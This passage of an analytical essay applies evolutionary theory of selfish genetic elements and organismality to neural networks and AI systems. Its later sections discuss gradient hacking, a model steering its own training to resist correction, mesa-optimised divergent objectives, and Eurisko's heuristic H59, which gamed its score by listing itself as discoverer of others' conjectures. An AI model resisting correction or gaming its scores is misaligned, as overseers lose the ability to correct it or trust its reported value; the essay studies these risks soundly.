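Scott and West's rule, that a suppressor spreads if it reduces fitness less than the cheat does, would be badly wrong for this driver. An unlinked suppressor that reduced its carriers' fitness by 1% would fail to spread, although the driver reduces fitness by 2.5% on average. Scott and West's model has the suppressor rescue the individual that carries it, whereas in Veller's model the driver harms later individuals with two copies of it, and recombination soon separates the suppressor from the benefit of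 preventing that harm.

Unlinked genes can still supply most of the suppressors because there are more of them. If chromosomes are equally long and do not recombine, most suppressors will be unlinked when the number of different chromosomes is more than 1 + 1/(2*δ*). This means at least 12 chromosomes for the weak driver above, but only two for one with a *δ* of 0.8. Veller notes that this conflicts with the conventional view that strong drive should favour linked suppressors. If suppressors also harm their carriers, unlinked suppression becomes less likely, sometimes drastically, because the harm offsets a larger share of an unlinked suppressor's small advantage.

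Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, also separate cheats that distort transmission from cheats that distort traits. They attribute the limits on both to enforcement and to "fitness alignment". A cheat depends on its host's reproduction, so it can fail without any suppressor, as the distorter with a *k* of 0.5 does in the table. That a genome works well is therefore not evidence that its other genes have been suppressing cheats. Patten and colleagues call for quantitative measures of internal conflict, which would help distinguish enforcement from fitness alignment.

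### Conditions for suppression

A cheat is likely to meet effective suppression under four conditions.

**The harm must reduce the reproduction of individuals that could carry a suppressor.** Suppose a cheat kills half of a mouse's eight embryos. If she could have raised all eight, she loses half her offspring. If she has milk for only five, she loses a fifth. If she has milk for only four, she loses none, and a suppressor that itself lowers fitness cannot spread. Schenkel, Patten and Ågren argue in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* that such compensation, along with mating systems and population structure, can weaken or remove the fitness losses that hold selfish elements back.

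**The suppressor does little harm.** A suppressor that is always active has to do especially little harm if the cheat is rare. If 4% of flies carry *SD*, and it halves the number of offspring of males but not of females, the average loss is 1% of offspring. An always-active suppressor that reduced offspring by more than this would decline.

**Many unlinked genes can suppress the cheat.** Being harmed by the cheat is not enough, because the genes must also be able to block its mechanism. *SD* seems vulnerable because changes to many genes can weaken it.

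**There is enough time.** Suppose one egg or sperm in a million carries a new unlinked suppressor of Veller's weak driver, and the suppressor does not otherwise reduce fitness. Each new copy has a 0.25% chance of becoming established. The first success would take about 200 generations in a population of a million, and about 20,000 generations in a population of 10,000. With an advantage of 0.125%, the suppressor would then take roughly 3,700 generations to become a hundred times as common. An ordinary tumour dies with its body, so there is no time for selection to favour a new suppressor of it. The body has only the defences that selection built up against earlier tumours.

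## Deciding whether the whole counts as one agent

Some conflict remains in almost every whole despite suppressors and policing, so the last step is to decide whether it is small enough to ignore. To treat a whole as one agent is to explain its traits as means to a single goal, as when a biologist says that a bird flies south to survive the winter. The bird needs no foresight, but the explanation has to predict correctly which traits selection will favour. The main criteria for when it will do so give the same answer for a human body but different answers for a honeybee colony, a lichen and a slime-mould slug, which is the crawling mass that starving amoebae form.

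### Cooperation and conflict as separate axes

Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, define an organism as a unit whose parts have evolved to cooperate extensively, with very little conflict. Strassmann explains in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University press release, that the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation, not conflict. A group can therefore be high or low on each. Queller and Strassmann, in *What is an organism?*, sort groups into four classes:

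| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Much cooperation | Organisms: a honeybee colony, a cell and its mitochondria | Societies: a human city, legumes and the bacteria in their roots |
| Little cooperation | Simple groups: a clone of aphids, cattle egrets and buffalo | Competitors: lions and gazelles |

A society can become an organism by losing most of its conflict, as the societies of honeybees' ancestors did, or a simple group can become one by gaining cooperation, as the ancestors of the alga *Volvox* did.

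Only actual conflict counts, so a honeybee colony qualifies even though its workers would still gain by having sons. *Beyond society* (2009), the paper behind the press release, also concludes that an organism's parts don't have to touch, be closely related or belong to one species. So Queller and Strassmann call the slime mould an "organism by aggregation". They use lichens, in which a fungus lives with algae or photosynthetic bacteria, to show that partners don't have to pass to the next generation together.

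Something can do a job for a whole without being part of it. Queller and Strassmann discuss a marine isopod, a relative of the woodlouse, that destroys a fish's tongue and attaches itself to the stump. The fish still seems to feed normally, and the isopod may even work as a tongue. However, these isopods damage the fish's tissue and slow its growth, and the two reproduce separately. Queller and Strassmann conclude that the pair is a host and a parasite.

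The criterion has no exact threshold for "very little" conflict, and the result depends on which conflicts one counts. Queller and Strassmann classify whales and mice as organisms after considering only conflicts between cells, leaving out meiotic drive and transposons. That is reasonable for comparing bodies with slime moulds, but it leaves open whether a body full of selfish genes still has one goal.

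### When a group maximises its own fitness

Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, use a stricter test. They ask when one can treat a group as if it were choosing its traits to maximise its expected reproductive success. A group is optimal if no other possible set of traits would give it more. The test consists of six links between this picture and natural selection:

| | If | Then | Clonal groups | No internal competition | Other groups |
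|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All groups are optimal | No gene's frequency is expected to change | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | All groups are optimal | No rare new variant spreads | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | All groups fall equally short | No gene's frequency is expected to change | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | All groups fall equally short | At least one new variant would spread | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Groups differ in fitness | Each gene's change equals its covariance with the groups' relative fitness | Yes | Yes | No |
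| 6 | No gene is changing and no new variant could spread | All groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

"No internal competition" means that all members of a group have the same expected reproductive success. Some may still turn out to be sterile, as long as they all had the same chances beforehand.

The proof starts from the Price equation for two levels. Members of a clone do not differ genetically, and members that cannot outcompete one another do not differ in expected fitness. In both cases, the covariance of fitness and the trait within groups is zero, which leaves

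*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*).

Selection then depends only on differences between groups. If all groups have the same fitness, the covariance is zero, which gives links 1 and 3. If their fitness differs, the equation itself is link 5. Link 2 holds because groups that contain a rare variant cannot do better than groups that are already optimal.

Link 4 holds because, if every clone in a population fell short of the optimum, a mutant with the right genotype would form a clone with the optimal traits. That clone would outproduce the others, so the mutation would spread. Link 6 follows from links 4 and 5. If no gene is changing, the groups must be equally fit (link 5), and if no new variant could spread, they cannot all fall short (link 4), so they must all be optimal.

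Without clones, link 4 can fail even if nobody competes. Suppose individuals pair up at random and both members of a pair always have the same number of offspring. Two ordinary individuals have four each, a mixed pair have three each and two mutants have six each. If 1% of the population are mutants, nearly all of them have ordinary partners. Mutants then average 3.03 offspring, compared with 3.99 for ordinary individuals, so they decline even though pairs of mutants do best. They would spread only if they already made up more than a quarter of the population. The population can be stable without being optimal, so link 6 fails too.

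If members differ genetically and compete, selection within groups can oppose selection between groups, and none of the links is guaranteed to hold. Such groups may still happen to be optimal, for example if the same trait value is best at both levels. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, a reply to Gardner and Grafen, argues that the links have two interpretations with different implications.

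### Insect colonies under the stricter test

Gardner and Grafen's model has no separate classes of members, whereas an insect colony has queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. All six links hold in the extended model, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits. Selection can act on the workers' genes only if the queen is related to the workers, but any relatedness above zero is enough. Once a sterile worker caste exists, the colony can therefore remain an agent in this sense even if queens evolve to mate with many males.

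Twyman and Gardner introduced new variants as whole colonies instead of single individuals. They suggest that doing the same in the earlier model could restore link 4 for groups without internal competition. This seems too generous if groups mix every generation. In the example with pairs, two mutants that arrived together would have six offspring each, but if those offspring then paired at random, the mutants would start to decline.

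A honeybee colony strictly fails the test, because all six links fail once workers reproduce. But Gardner and Grafen think that policing represses competition enough that most of the colony's traits can be understood as serving the colony. They point out that the theory of individual adaptation uses a similar approximation by assuming unbiased genetic transmission.

Their argument also implies that policing is not an adaptation of the colony. One can treat the colony as an agent only after policing has removed most competition, so an explanation of how policing evolved can appeal to the workers' own inclusive fitness but not to the colony's goals.

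### Permanent commitment and unity of purpose

Boomsma's criterion depends on whether the parts can return to independent reproduction, not on how much conflict remains. As Bourke summarises it, the parts of an organism have permanently lost that ability, and no outside genes can enter the group after its founding. Insect workers count as such parts if their caste is fixed before adulthood and they cannot mate. Laying unfertilised eggs does not rule them out, so the worker-laid eggs that break Gardner and Grafen's links do not disqualify a honeybee colony.

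For a cell and an unrelated partner it has taken in to count as one organism, the partner has to live entirely inside the cell and reproduce with it, as mitochondria do. That would exclude lichens whose partners disperse separately. Slime-mould slugs also seem to fail, because cells from several clones can join and each cell could have kept living alone if food had lasted. Bourke prefers a broader concept, individuality, which increases as the parts' interests coincide more and is highest in organisms.

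Classifying a group permanently as one agent can hide changes in how it works. *Contextual organismality* criticises classifications that treat groups as static and recommends studying the ecological processes that strengthen or dissolve them. For example, when a honeybee colony loses its queen, the workers still cannot mate, but policing stops, so the colony's interests no longer reliably predict their behaviour.

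In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha counts a whole as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits contribute to the same goal. Since even ordinary organisms have some internal conflict, he treats agency as an idealisation, somewhat like a physicist's frictionless surface. One advantage of this view is that the idealisation can suit some traits better than others. Honeybees that forage or defend the nest serve an interest that nearly all members share. But *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller 2007) also describes conflicts within insect colonies over sex ratios, which female becomes queen and who produces the males.

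The traits may not always separate this neatly. Twyman and Gardner note that conflict over the sex ratio can also make a colony worse at things not in dispute.

### The paradox of the organism

Patten and colleagues describe the paradox of the organism, which is that organisms seem to function as coherent, purposeful entities even though selfish genetic elements and cancer cells can erode them from within. A mouse with the *t* haplotype finds food, avoids cats and cares for its young much as other mice do, even though *t* disables half of its sperm.

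Low residual conflict explains much of this. Genes don't conflict over most of a body's traits, because even a selfish gene usually needs the body to survive and reproduce. For example, *t* would gain nothing from making a mouse worse at escaping cats. Where a gene does gain by distorting a trait, suppression should keep the trait close to what is best for most of the genome if it reduces fitness only slightly, as in Scott and West's model.

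A whole can also behave coherently when its parts have different interests, if one part controls the outcome. Queller and Strassmann's *The social organism* extends Leigh's metaphor of a parliament to parties and committees. In a honeybee colony, for example, adult workers control which larvae become queens. But different parts can control different decisions, so coherent behaviour does not show that every trait serves the same interest.

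Conflict can harm particular bodies or populations even when it is low on average. A tumour can kill an animal whose species has excellent defences, and some cheats, such as the driving X chromosome *SR*, have no known suppressor.

The paradox would be easier to resolve if cheats were not part of the organism. Publishers Weekly's *The Paradox of the Organism*, a review of a 2025 book edited by J. Arvid Ågren and Manus Patten, mentions a contributor who regards conflict between levels as a metaphor and selfish parts such as cancers as separate from the organism. This view fits the contagious cancer of dogs, which has its own lineage and moves between hosts, but it fits *t* less well because *t* spans a third of a chromosome and presumably includes many genes that the mouse needs.

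### When conflict dissolves a whole

Conflict among the parts may grow until the whole no longer counts as an individual. Patten, in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, calls this a major reversion and proposes two measures of how close a whole is to one. Fitness unity concerns how much harm this conflict could do, and trait unity concerns how far the parts' optimal strategies differ.

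An invented example shows why both are useful. Suppose that a whole does best when some trait has a value of 50, and that it loses a percentage of its offspring equal to 0.01 times the square of any deviation from 50. A part that does best at 40 could then reduce the whole's offspring by 1% by moving the trait to 40. If the multiplier were 1 instead of 0.01, a part that does best at 48 could reduce them by 4%. The part's optimum is closer to the whole's in the second case, but the conflict could do four times the harm.

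After a reversion, a body might stay in one piece while its traits become, in Patten's description, compromises among competing sub-agents. Explaining those traits by a single goal would then give wrong predictions, even though the body still looked like an organism.

The slime-mould experiment with well-mixed spores, in which many clones lost the ability to form fruiting bodies alone, is probably the nearest thing to an experimental reversion. But slime moulds can live as single cells for many generations, as West and colleagues point out, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily conflict could break up an animal body, whose cells have no such way of life to return to. A few animal cells have come to live independently as contagious cancers, but the dogs and Tasmanian devils they infect remain multicellular.

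### Are human societies becoming individuals?

Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism in the nineteenth century. According to *Human societal development*, some scientists have suggested since the mid-1990s that humans may be undergoing an evolutionary transition in which societies become a new level of individual. They point out that societies are growing more complex and that they function in some ways like organisms or insect colonies.

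*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) argues that this misapplies the theory. Human societies typically do not reproduce autonomously as groups, and natural selection does not act on them through differences in reproduction. A city may grow because people move there, and a state may outlast its rivals or absorb them, but neither has thereby reproduced. The paper warns that relaxing the conditions to include such cases might make the theory incoherent. It accepts that the broader idea of major transitions may still help explain social change.

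Some human groups do split into daughter groups, but people also move between groups, marry outsiders and adopt other groups' customs. This mixing makes it hard for selection among groups to build up differences, which is a strong objection to the claim that societies are following the same path as cells and insects.

A society that lacks these conditions can still be an organism in Queller and Strassmann's sense, because their criterion concerns how the parts behave, not how the group reproduces. They exclude cities because the human colony, though it requires a great deal of cooperation, is "far too full of conflicts" (*What is the meaning of 'one'?*).

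### Comparing the criteria

Which criterion to use depends on the question. Gardner and Grafen's criterion is best for predicting which traits selection will favour, because it identifies what makes such predictions fail. Queller and Strassmann's is better for describing how well a whole works now, and Boomsma's for judging whether its parts could return to independent life. Okasha's allows different answers for different traits, which seems best for a whole like the honeybee colony.

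The table applies each criterion to the same cases, including some that its authors may not have discussed.

| Whole | Much cooperation, little conflict (Queller and Strassmann) | Group maximises its fitness (Gardner and Grafen) | Permanent commitment in a closed group (Boomsma) | Unity of purpose (Okasha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Yes | Yes, ignoring mutations and biased transmission | Yes | Yes, as a close approximation |
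| Honeybee colony with a queen | Yes | Approximately, but not strictly | Yes | For most traits, but not for who produces the males |
| Slime-mould slug from one clone | Yes | Yes, ignoring mutations | No | Yes, while the slug lasts |
| Slime-mould slug from several clones | Yes, if actual conflict is low | No, unless something represses competition | No | Doubtful, especially over which cells become spores |
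| Lichen | Yes | The model does not cover two species | No, if the partners disperse separately | Depends on how closely the partners' reproduction is linked |
| Human society | No, too much conflict | No | No | Only for goals that its members share |

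## Applying the test to a single neural network trained by gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers, usually by gradient descent. The network's parts are its parameters and the circuits or subnetworks they form. These parts do not have offspring, so before applying the test, we need to know what training does to a part in place of reproduction.

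### How gradient descent changes the parts

Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For each parameter, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. This is the parameter's slope, and the slopes together make up the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with larger steps where the slope is steeper.

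Suppose a network has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and its output is *u* + *v*. The right answer is 10, and the loss is (*u* + *v* − 10)². If *u* is 2 and *v* is 3, the loss is 25 and its slope with respect to each parameter is 2 × (5 − 10) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1 (the number that multiplies the slope to set the step size), both parameters rise by 1 and the loss falls to 9. The next step lowers it to 3.24.

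Each gradient step starts and ends with one copy of *u* and one copy of *v*. Neither can become more common than the other, so the within-group term of the Price equation has no counterpart here. A honeybee colony needs policing because its workers would otherwise gain by laying eggs, but no similar gain is possible for a parameter trained on a single shared loss.

One circuit can still grow more than another, which looks more like competition. Suppose two circuits add to the same output, and each one's contribution is the product of two equal parameters. The contributions start at 0.04 and 0.01, and the target output is 1. The loss gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter in its circuit, so with small steps both contributions grow by the same percentage and end at 0.8 and 0.2. But both grow only because they reduce the shared loss. If one circuit weakened the other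 while the output was still too low, the loss would rise, and training would reduce that effect.

### Where gradient descent matches natural selection

Biology would be a better guide to trained networks if gradient descent worked like natural selection. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analysed a simple form of selection in which the parent is a list of numbers and each of its several offspring is a copy with small random changes to every number. The best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent is better. On average, this moves the list in the direction gradient descent would take, without calculating a gradient.

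Each mutation has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If mutations are small enough, only the part along the gradient affects the loss, so selection acts on that alone. The parts at right angles are equally likely to go either way, so they cancel out on average. With one offspring per generation and random changes of typical size *σ*, the average progress is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*.

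Whitelam tested this on a network with 241 parameters that learned part of a sine curve. The average loss over 480 runs closely followed a version of gradient descent with fixed-length steps, until the gradient became too small compared with the mutations. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) had earlier derived a similar result. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic) also describes a limit in which the two methods are equivalent.

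Whitelam's model depends on several conditions:

- The loss for a given list of numbers never changes.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers with a fixed length.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are very small.
- Each generation has a single parent.
- Offspring inherit from that parent alone, so there is no recombination.

Most real populations violate several of these conditions. The last two are not essential if a larger population mixes its genes thoroughly and the other conditions hold. Even then, only the average direction matches. Developers usually estimate each gradient from a small sample of training examples, and sampling errors may push two parameters the same way every time, whereas mutations in Whitelam's model change each parameter independently.

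Selection is also slower, because random movements at right angles to the gradient do harm wherever the loss surface curves. Whitelam estimates the slowdown, for one offspring per generation, as 2π times the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. With a million parameters and equal curvature in every direction, selection would be millions of times slower than gradient descent. For the uneven curvatures measured in neural networks, the formula gives a slowdown of about 24 to 470 times. Whitelam presents the estimate as a plausible scaling argument, not a proof.

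The most important limit of the comparison is that offspring in this model succeed or fail as whole genomes. No number in the list can enter more offspring than another, so nothing in the model corresponds to meiotic drive. The result supports comparing gradient descent with selection on wholes, but it is not evidence about conflict within them, because the model has no such conflict.

### Could a part protect itself from training?

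Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* discusses the possibility that a trained model with its own objective might act in ways that steer its updates. This resembles meiotic drive, in which a genetic element persists by biasing the process that passes it on instead of by helping the organism.

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that a subnetwork could hardly do this in supervised training, where the model learns from examples it cannot influence. Suppose a subnetwork adds an error of *gh* to the output, where *h* is the strength of its own activity and *g* is the strength of its connection to the rest of the network. If the correct output is zero, the loss is (*gh*)². When *g* and *h* are both 1, the slope of the loss with respect to each is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers both to 0.8 and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.41.

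Training thus weakens the subnetwork and its connection at the same time. In a larger network, it would also change the subnetwork's inputs and make later parts less sensitive to its output. Weakening one of these can't prevent changes to the others, because training adjusts each parameter according to the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter.

Gradient descent also can't bargain with the parts of a network. In its simplest form, it keeps no record of earlier steps, so a part gets no credit for having lowered the loss before. It responds only to the slope at the current position, so a jump in the loss further away does not affect the step. Many practical versions keep running averages of past gradients, but these smooth or rescale the steps and do not reward a part for past usefulness.

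Conjecture contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which can accept any change that lowers the loss overall. If one part of a mutant raises the loss by 0.1 and another lowers it by 0.3, the mutant can replace its parent. Gradient descent would have adjusted both parts to lower the loss. Conjecture therefore expects self-protecting parts to appear more readily under genetic algorithms. Whitelam's result makes this less convincing, at least for small mutations. A harmful change can survive for a while if it occurs alongside a useful one, but selection still moves every parameter towards lower loss on average.

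Conjecture's argument has little experimental support. Its author formed this view after trying and failing to construct toy examples by hand, and admits that the failure might reflect a lack of creativity. In a comment on Hubinger's post, another researcher describes training a network to misread one handwritten digit as another, in a way meant to resist correction. Further training corrected the error anyway, but the researcher had not tried very hard to prevent this. I put more weight on the mathematics than on these attempts, because it also shows where the argument should fail.

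The resemblance to meiotic drive is also limited. When a driver disables rival sperm, its own copies take their place in the next generation. A part of a network has no rival versions to replace, so if it escapes correction, it persists without spreading.

Gradient descent has no direct counterpart of recombination, which can break up a driver's components and also tests each gene with many different partners. Gradient descent calculates each parameter's slope separately, but with all the other parameters at their current values. Dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, comes somewhat closer because the remaining units have to work in changing combinations. But it could also favour backup copies, which might make an unwanted part harder to remove.

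### Parts that the shared loss does not fully control

Conjecture's argument requires the shared loss to have a slope with respect to every part. Some networks contain steps that block gradients, either by design or because the step has no usable slope, as when the network picks one of several options. If a part affects the loss only through such a step, the shared loss can neither correct nor strengthen it, so the part stays as it is.

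Very weak slopes have a similar effect. Suppose a part adds ½*kb*² to the loss, where *b* measures how far the part departs from what is best for the network. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a *k* of 1, *b* halves about every seven steps. If *k* is one millionth, halving *b* takes about seven million steps, possibly more than the whole training run, though the same *b* also adds only a millionth as much to the loss. Conjecture notes other gaps, such as the limits engineers place on the size of updates. It suggests that engineers could find most of these gaps without knowing what the affected part does.

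A more serious possibility is that a part has a loss of its own. Designers sometimes add a local or auxiliary loss to encourage part of a network to behave in a certain way. Suppose the shared loss is *b*², which pulls a part towards 0, and a local loss of weight 0.1 pulls it towards 1. Training then minimises

*b*² + 0.1(*b* − 1)².

The slope is 2*b* + 0.2(*b* − 1), which is zero when *b* = 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. The part settles close to the value that is best for the network, and the shared loss is about 0.008. If the local loss had a weight of 1, the part would settle at 0.5 and the shared loss would be 0.25. If no gradient from the shared loss reached the part, the part would settle at 1, however small the local weight.

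Blocking is not the only way for the part to reach 1. Suppose another part, *d*, also affects the output and has no local loss. The shared loss is now (*b* + *d*)², and training minimises

(*b* + *d*)² + 0.1(*b* − 1)².

Both terms are zero when *b* = 1 and *d* = −1. The part with the local loss reaches its own optimum, and the other part cancels its effect on the output. This resembles a population in which a driver and a suppressor have both spread, so that crosses within it look fair. The shared loss is lower than when *b* settled at 0.09, but it jumps to 1 if *d* later stops working. A low shared loss is therefore weak evidence that a part with its own loss has stayed close to what is best for the whole.

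Conjecture also excludes training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs affect its later training data, because the model could then influence which of its behaviours training strengthens. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning on large language models, so the argument covers less of their training than it did in 2023.

### Why training might produce subagents

The parts discussed so far have had only the objectives that their losses gave them. But a part might behave as though it had an objective even if it has no loss of its own and doesn't reproduce. A part's objective is divergent if its behaviour tends to bring about a result that differs from what the whole is selected or trained for. Like a gene's "interest", a part's "objective" doesn't imply that it has motives.

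MIRI, an AI safety research institute, uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives three reasons the problem arises. An agent may divide its goal into subgoals, as when a house-building agent creates a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs. A subsystem that is supposed to refer back to the whole agent's goal might instead learn to convince the rest of the agent that it is doing its job. And a search through many possible solutions may find one that contains a misaligned subsystem.

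Demski and Garrabrant think the problem might not be very hard for subsystems that people fully design, or for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. Gradient descent counts as search, because developers choose the loss and the network's general structure but not the circuits that training produces.

*Selection processes for subagents*, a forum post that describes itself as rough thoughts, lists five ways in which training might favour several agent-like parts:

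- Preparing several plans in parallel saves time. An animal that may soon have to fight or flee could work out both plans before it knows how strong the predator is.
- Several small circuits may be easier to find than one large circuit that does the same job, because each small circuit constrains fewer parameters.
- A network that has to predict groups of people or animals might contain models of them, which might then begin to influence its own decisions.
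- If different goals matter at different times, separate circuits for each may be easier to learn than one circuit for all of them.
- Parts that look for one another's mistakes may improve the result, much as debate or adversarial testing can.

The post also suggests experiments, including one in which a network must do most of a task before its last layer receives a crucial piece of information. If the parallel-planning idea is right, the network should develop separate circuits for the different possibilities and select between them at the end.

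Training would produce most of these subagents because they lower the shared loss, so they resemble a body's specialised cells more than cheats. Even the adversarial parts would persist because their disagreements improved the whole network's output. The models of other agents are a partial exception, because training would favour them for their predictions, and their influence on decisions would be a side effect. If that influence raised the loss, training should reduce it. The post does not claim that any trained network has such subagents, or treat their existence in the human brain as settled.

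A more recent theoretical paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), takes as a central hypothesis that higher-level agents consist of interacting subagents with their own preferences. It discusses ways to combine several probability judgements into one. This could be a useful way to describe a network without showing that the network really divides into those subagents. If a network gives an event a probability of 60%, that could be the average of two subagents' estimates of 80% and 40%, or of 70% and 50%, or the network could have no subagents at all. Distinguishing these cases would require evidence from inside the network, such as what happens when an experimenter disables one circuit.

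### How noise hides small conflicts

Training might also leave conflicts in place because their effects are too small. An essay called "Coalitional Darwinism", published in 2026 on the site *Fruit of Preterition*, starts from a known limit on natural selection. In a finite population, some types become more common by chance alone. If a type's fitness differs from that of the others by a fraction *s* in a population of effective size *N*, selection reliably affects it only if

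|*s*|*N* ≥ 1.

With a population of 1,000, a 1% disadvantage gives a value of 10 (population size times disadvantage), so selection will usually remove the type. A disadvantage of 0.01% gives 0.1, and the outcome is mostly luck. Biologists call this limit on selection the drift barrier.

The essay applies the limit to parts and wholes together. Suppose a selfish variant of a part gains a fraction *s* in its own reproduction and reduces the reproduction of the whole by *m* times as much. Selection among parts can favour the variant, and selection among wholes will fail to remove it, if

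1/*N*_parts ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(*m* × *N*_wholes).

For example, with a million parts, 1,000 wholes and an *m* of 0.1, any gain between 0.0001% and 1% falls in this range. At the upper end, the whole loses 0.1% of its offspring. The range disappears if *m* × *N*_wholes exceeds *N*_parts, for instance when a small gain for the part does great harm to the whole.

The essay's conclusion that weak selection on wholes leaves some conflict in place follows fairly directly from this model. Its further suggestion that lineages benefit from leaving some conflict unsuppressed, because it supplies variation for later selection, is much more speculative. A commenter on a 2026 sequel, *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution*, objects that mutations usually spread because they are directly beneficial, not because they make later selection easier. The essay's author largely agrees that selection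 for future adaptability at the expense of present fitness would be unusual.

The author also calls the essay an "elaborate metaphor" for neural networks and leaves the mathematics of the connection for later work. The sequel compares how genomes and networks vary. Its author expects a similar account of slightly harmful variation to hold for deep learning, but has not shown that it does.

Only half of the range carries over to a single network. Parameters don't reproduce, so they have no *s* of their own and nothing corresponds to the lower limit. The upper limit does have a rough counterpart, because each training step estimates the gradient from a sample of examples. Let *g* be a parameter's true slope and *e* the typical error in one estimate. Over *n* steps, the true slope moves the parameter by an amount proportional to *ng*, while independent errors typically move it by an amount proportional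 to *e*√*n*. The true slope dominates once

*n* > (*e*/*g*)².

If the error is 100 times the slope, this takes 10,000 steps, and if it is 1,000 times the slope, it takes a million. A slightly harmful part may therefore survive training, as a slightly harmful gene may survive selection. But a selfish gene gains from the harm it does, so selection among parts keeps favoring its spread. In a network with one shared loss, nothing favors the harmful part in this way, and the errors are as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it.

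### Objectives that cost nothing in training

Apart from the exceptions above, there is good reason to expect gradient descent to reduce divergence that raises the training loss. But it may not remove every divergent objective, because an objective may have no effect on the loss during training and cause trouble only when conditions change.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning completely destroys the dirt, so it cleans well, and training that rewards cleaning creates no pressure to change the objective. If the robot later learned that the dirt still existed, it might stop cleaning or start destroying furniture.

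A network with two parameters shows why longer training may not help. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is what the developers want the network to respond to and *x*₂ is something else that is always present with it in training. When both are present, the right output is 1. The loss is therefore (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², and its slope with respect to *w*₁ always equals its slope with respect to *w*₂.

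If *w*₁ starts at 0.2 and *w*₂ at 0, both rise by 0.4, and training ends at 0.6 and 0.4 with zero loss. But when *x*₁ appears alone, the output is 0.6 instead of 1, and when *x*₂ appears alone, it is 0.4 instead of 0. More training on the same examples would not change either parameter, because both slopes are zero. Many developers also penalise large parameters, but a weak penalty would move both towards 0.5, so the network would rely even more on *x*₂.

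Under the biological threshold for suppression, a cheat survives if it does less harm than its suppressor. The dependence on *x*₂ is a more extreme case because it does no harm in training, so even a harmless correction would have no advantage. It resembles a tumour that appears after an animal has finished reproducing, when selection has little or no effect on it.

The robot also shows that a network can count as one agent and still have the wrong objective. Its parts need not conflict, since all of them may help to minimise the amount of stuff. In Okasha's terms, the robot would have unity of purpose. So evidence that a network's parts work together is not evidence that the network has the objective its developers intended.

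Developers can make the loss penalize a hidden divergence by including training examples that reveal it. Suppose that *x*₁ appears alone in one training example out of 1,000, again with a correct output of 1. The loss now has a small slope that moves *w*₁ towards 1 and *w*₂ towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining error halves about every 7,000 steps. If *x*₁ appeared alone in one example out of ten, it would halve about every 70 steps. But developers can add such examples only if they suspect that the network might be responding to *x*₂.

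## Applying the test to AI systems whose parts are scored or copied separately

Parameters gain no advantage from competing when a network is trained on one shared loss. In other AI systems, each rule, agent or copy of a model has its own score, which may determine whether it runs, learns or is copied. The within-group term of the Price equation can then differ from zero, so a part may succeed while the whole does worse. Judging such a system requires knowing what the score measures and whether a part can raise it without helping the whole.

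### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, and also wrote new ones. Eurisko stored every heuristic and every other concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot, called Worth, rated how useful the concept had been from 0 to 1,000. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules with a higher Worth, and a rule that had succeeded many times became a candidate for generalisation. A high score could therefore act somewhat like reproductive success, leading to more use and more variants.

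In some tasks the score was hard to fake. Eurisko designed fleets for Traveller, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on spaceships, and tested them in simulated battles. Energy guns began with a Worth of 500, but ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them, so fleets with energy guns kept losing and the guns' Worth fell to 100. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that the slot recording each concept's creator at first always contained Lenat's name, but increasingly contained the name of a heuristic.

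Records of this kind were easier to exploit than battles. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first. He later found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose ten rules each make one good conjecture, and every rule named as a discoverer gets a point. Each of the ten has one point, and an eleventh rule that adds its name to every conjecture has ten. Splitting each point among the discoverers doesn't help, because the ten rules then have half a point each and the eleventh has five. A better method is to switch off one rule at a time and count how many conjectures disappear. Each of the ten then scores one, and the eleventh scores zero. But the program has to run again for each rule tested, and if two rules can do the same job, both appear useless.

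Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard written in it. He finally chose a different remedy, setting aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. A suppressor in a genome can work similarly, because the cheat usually cannot rewrite it.

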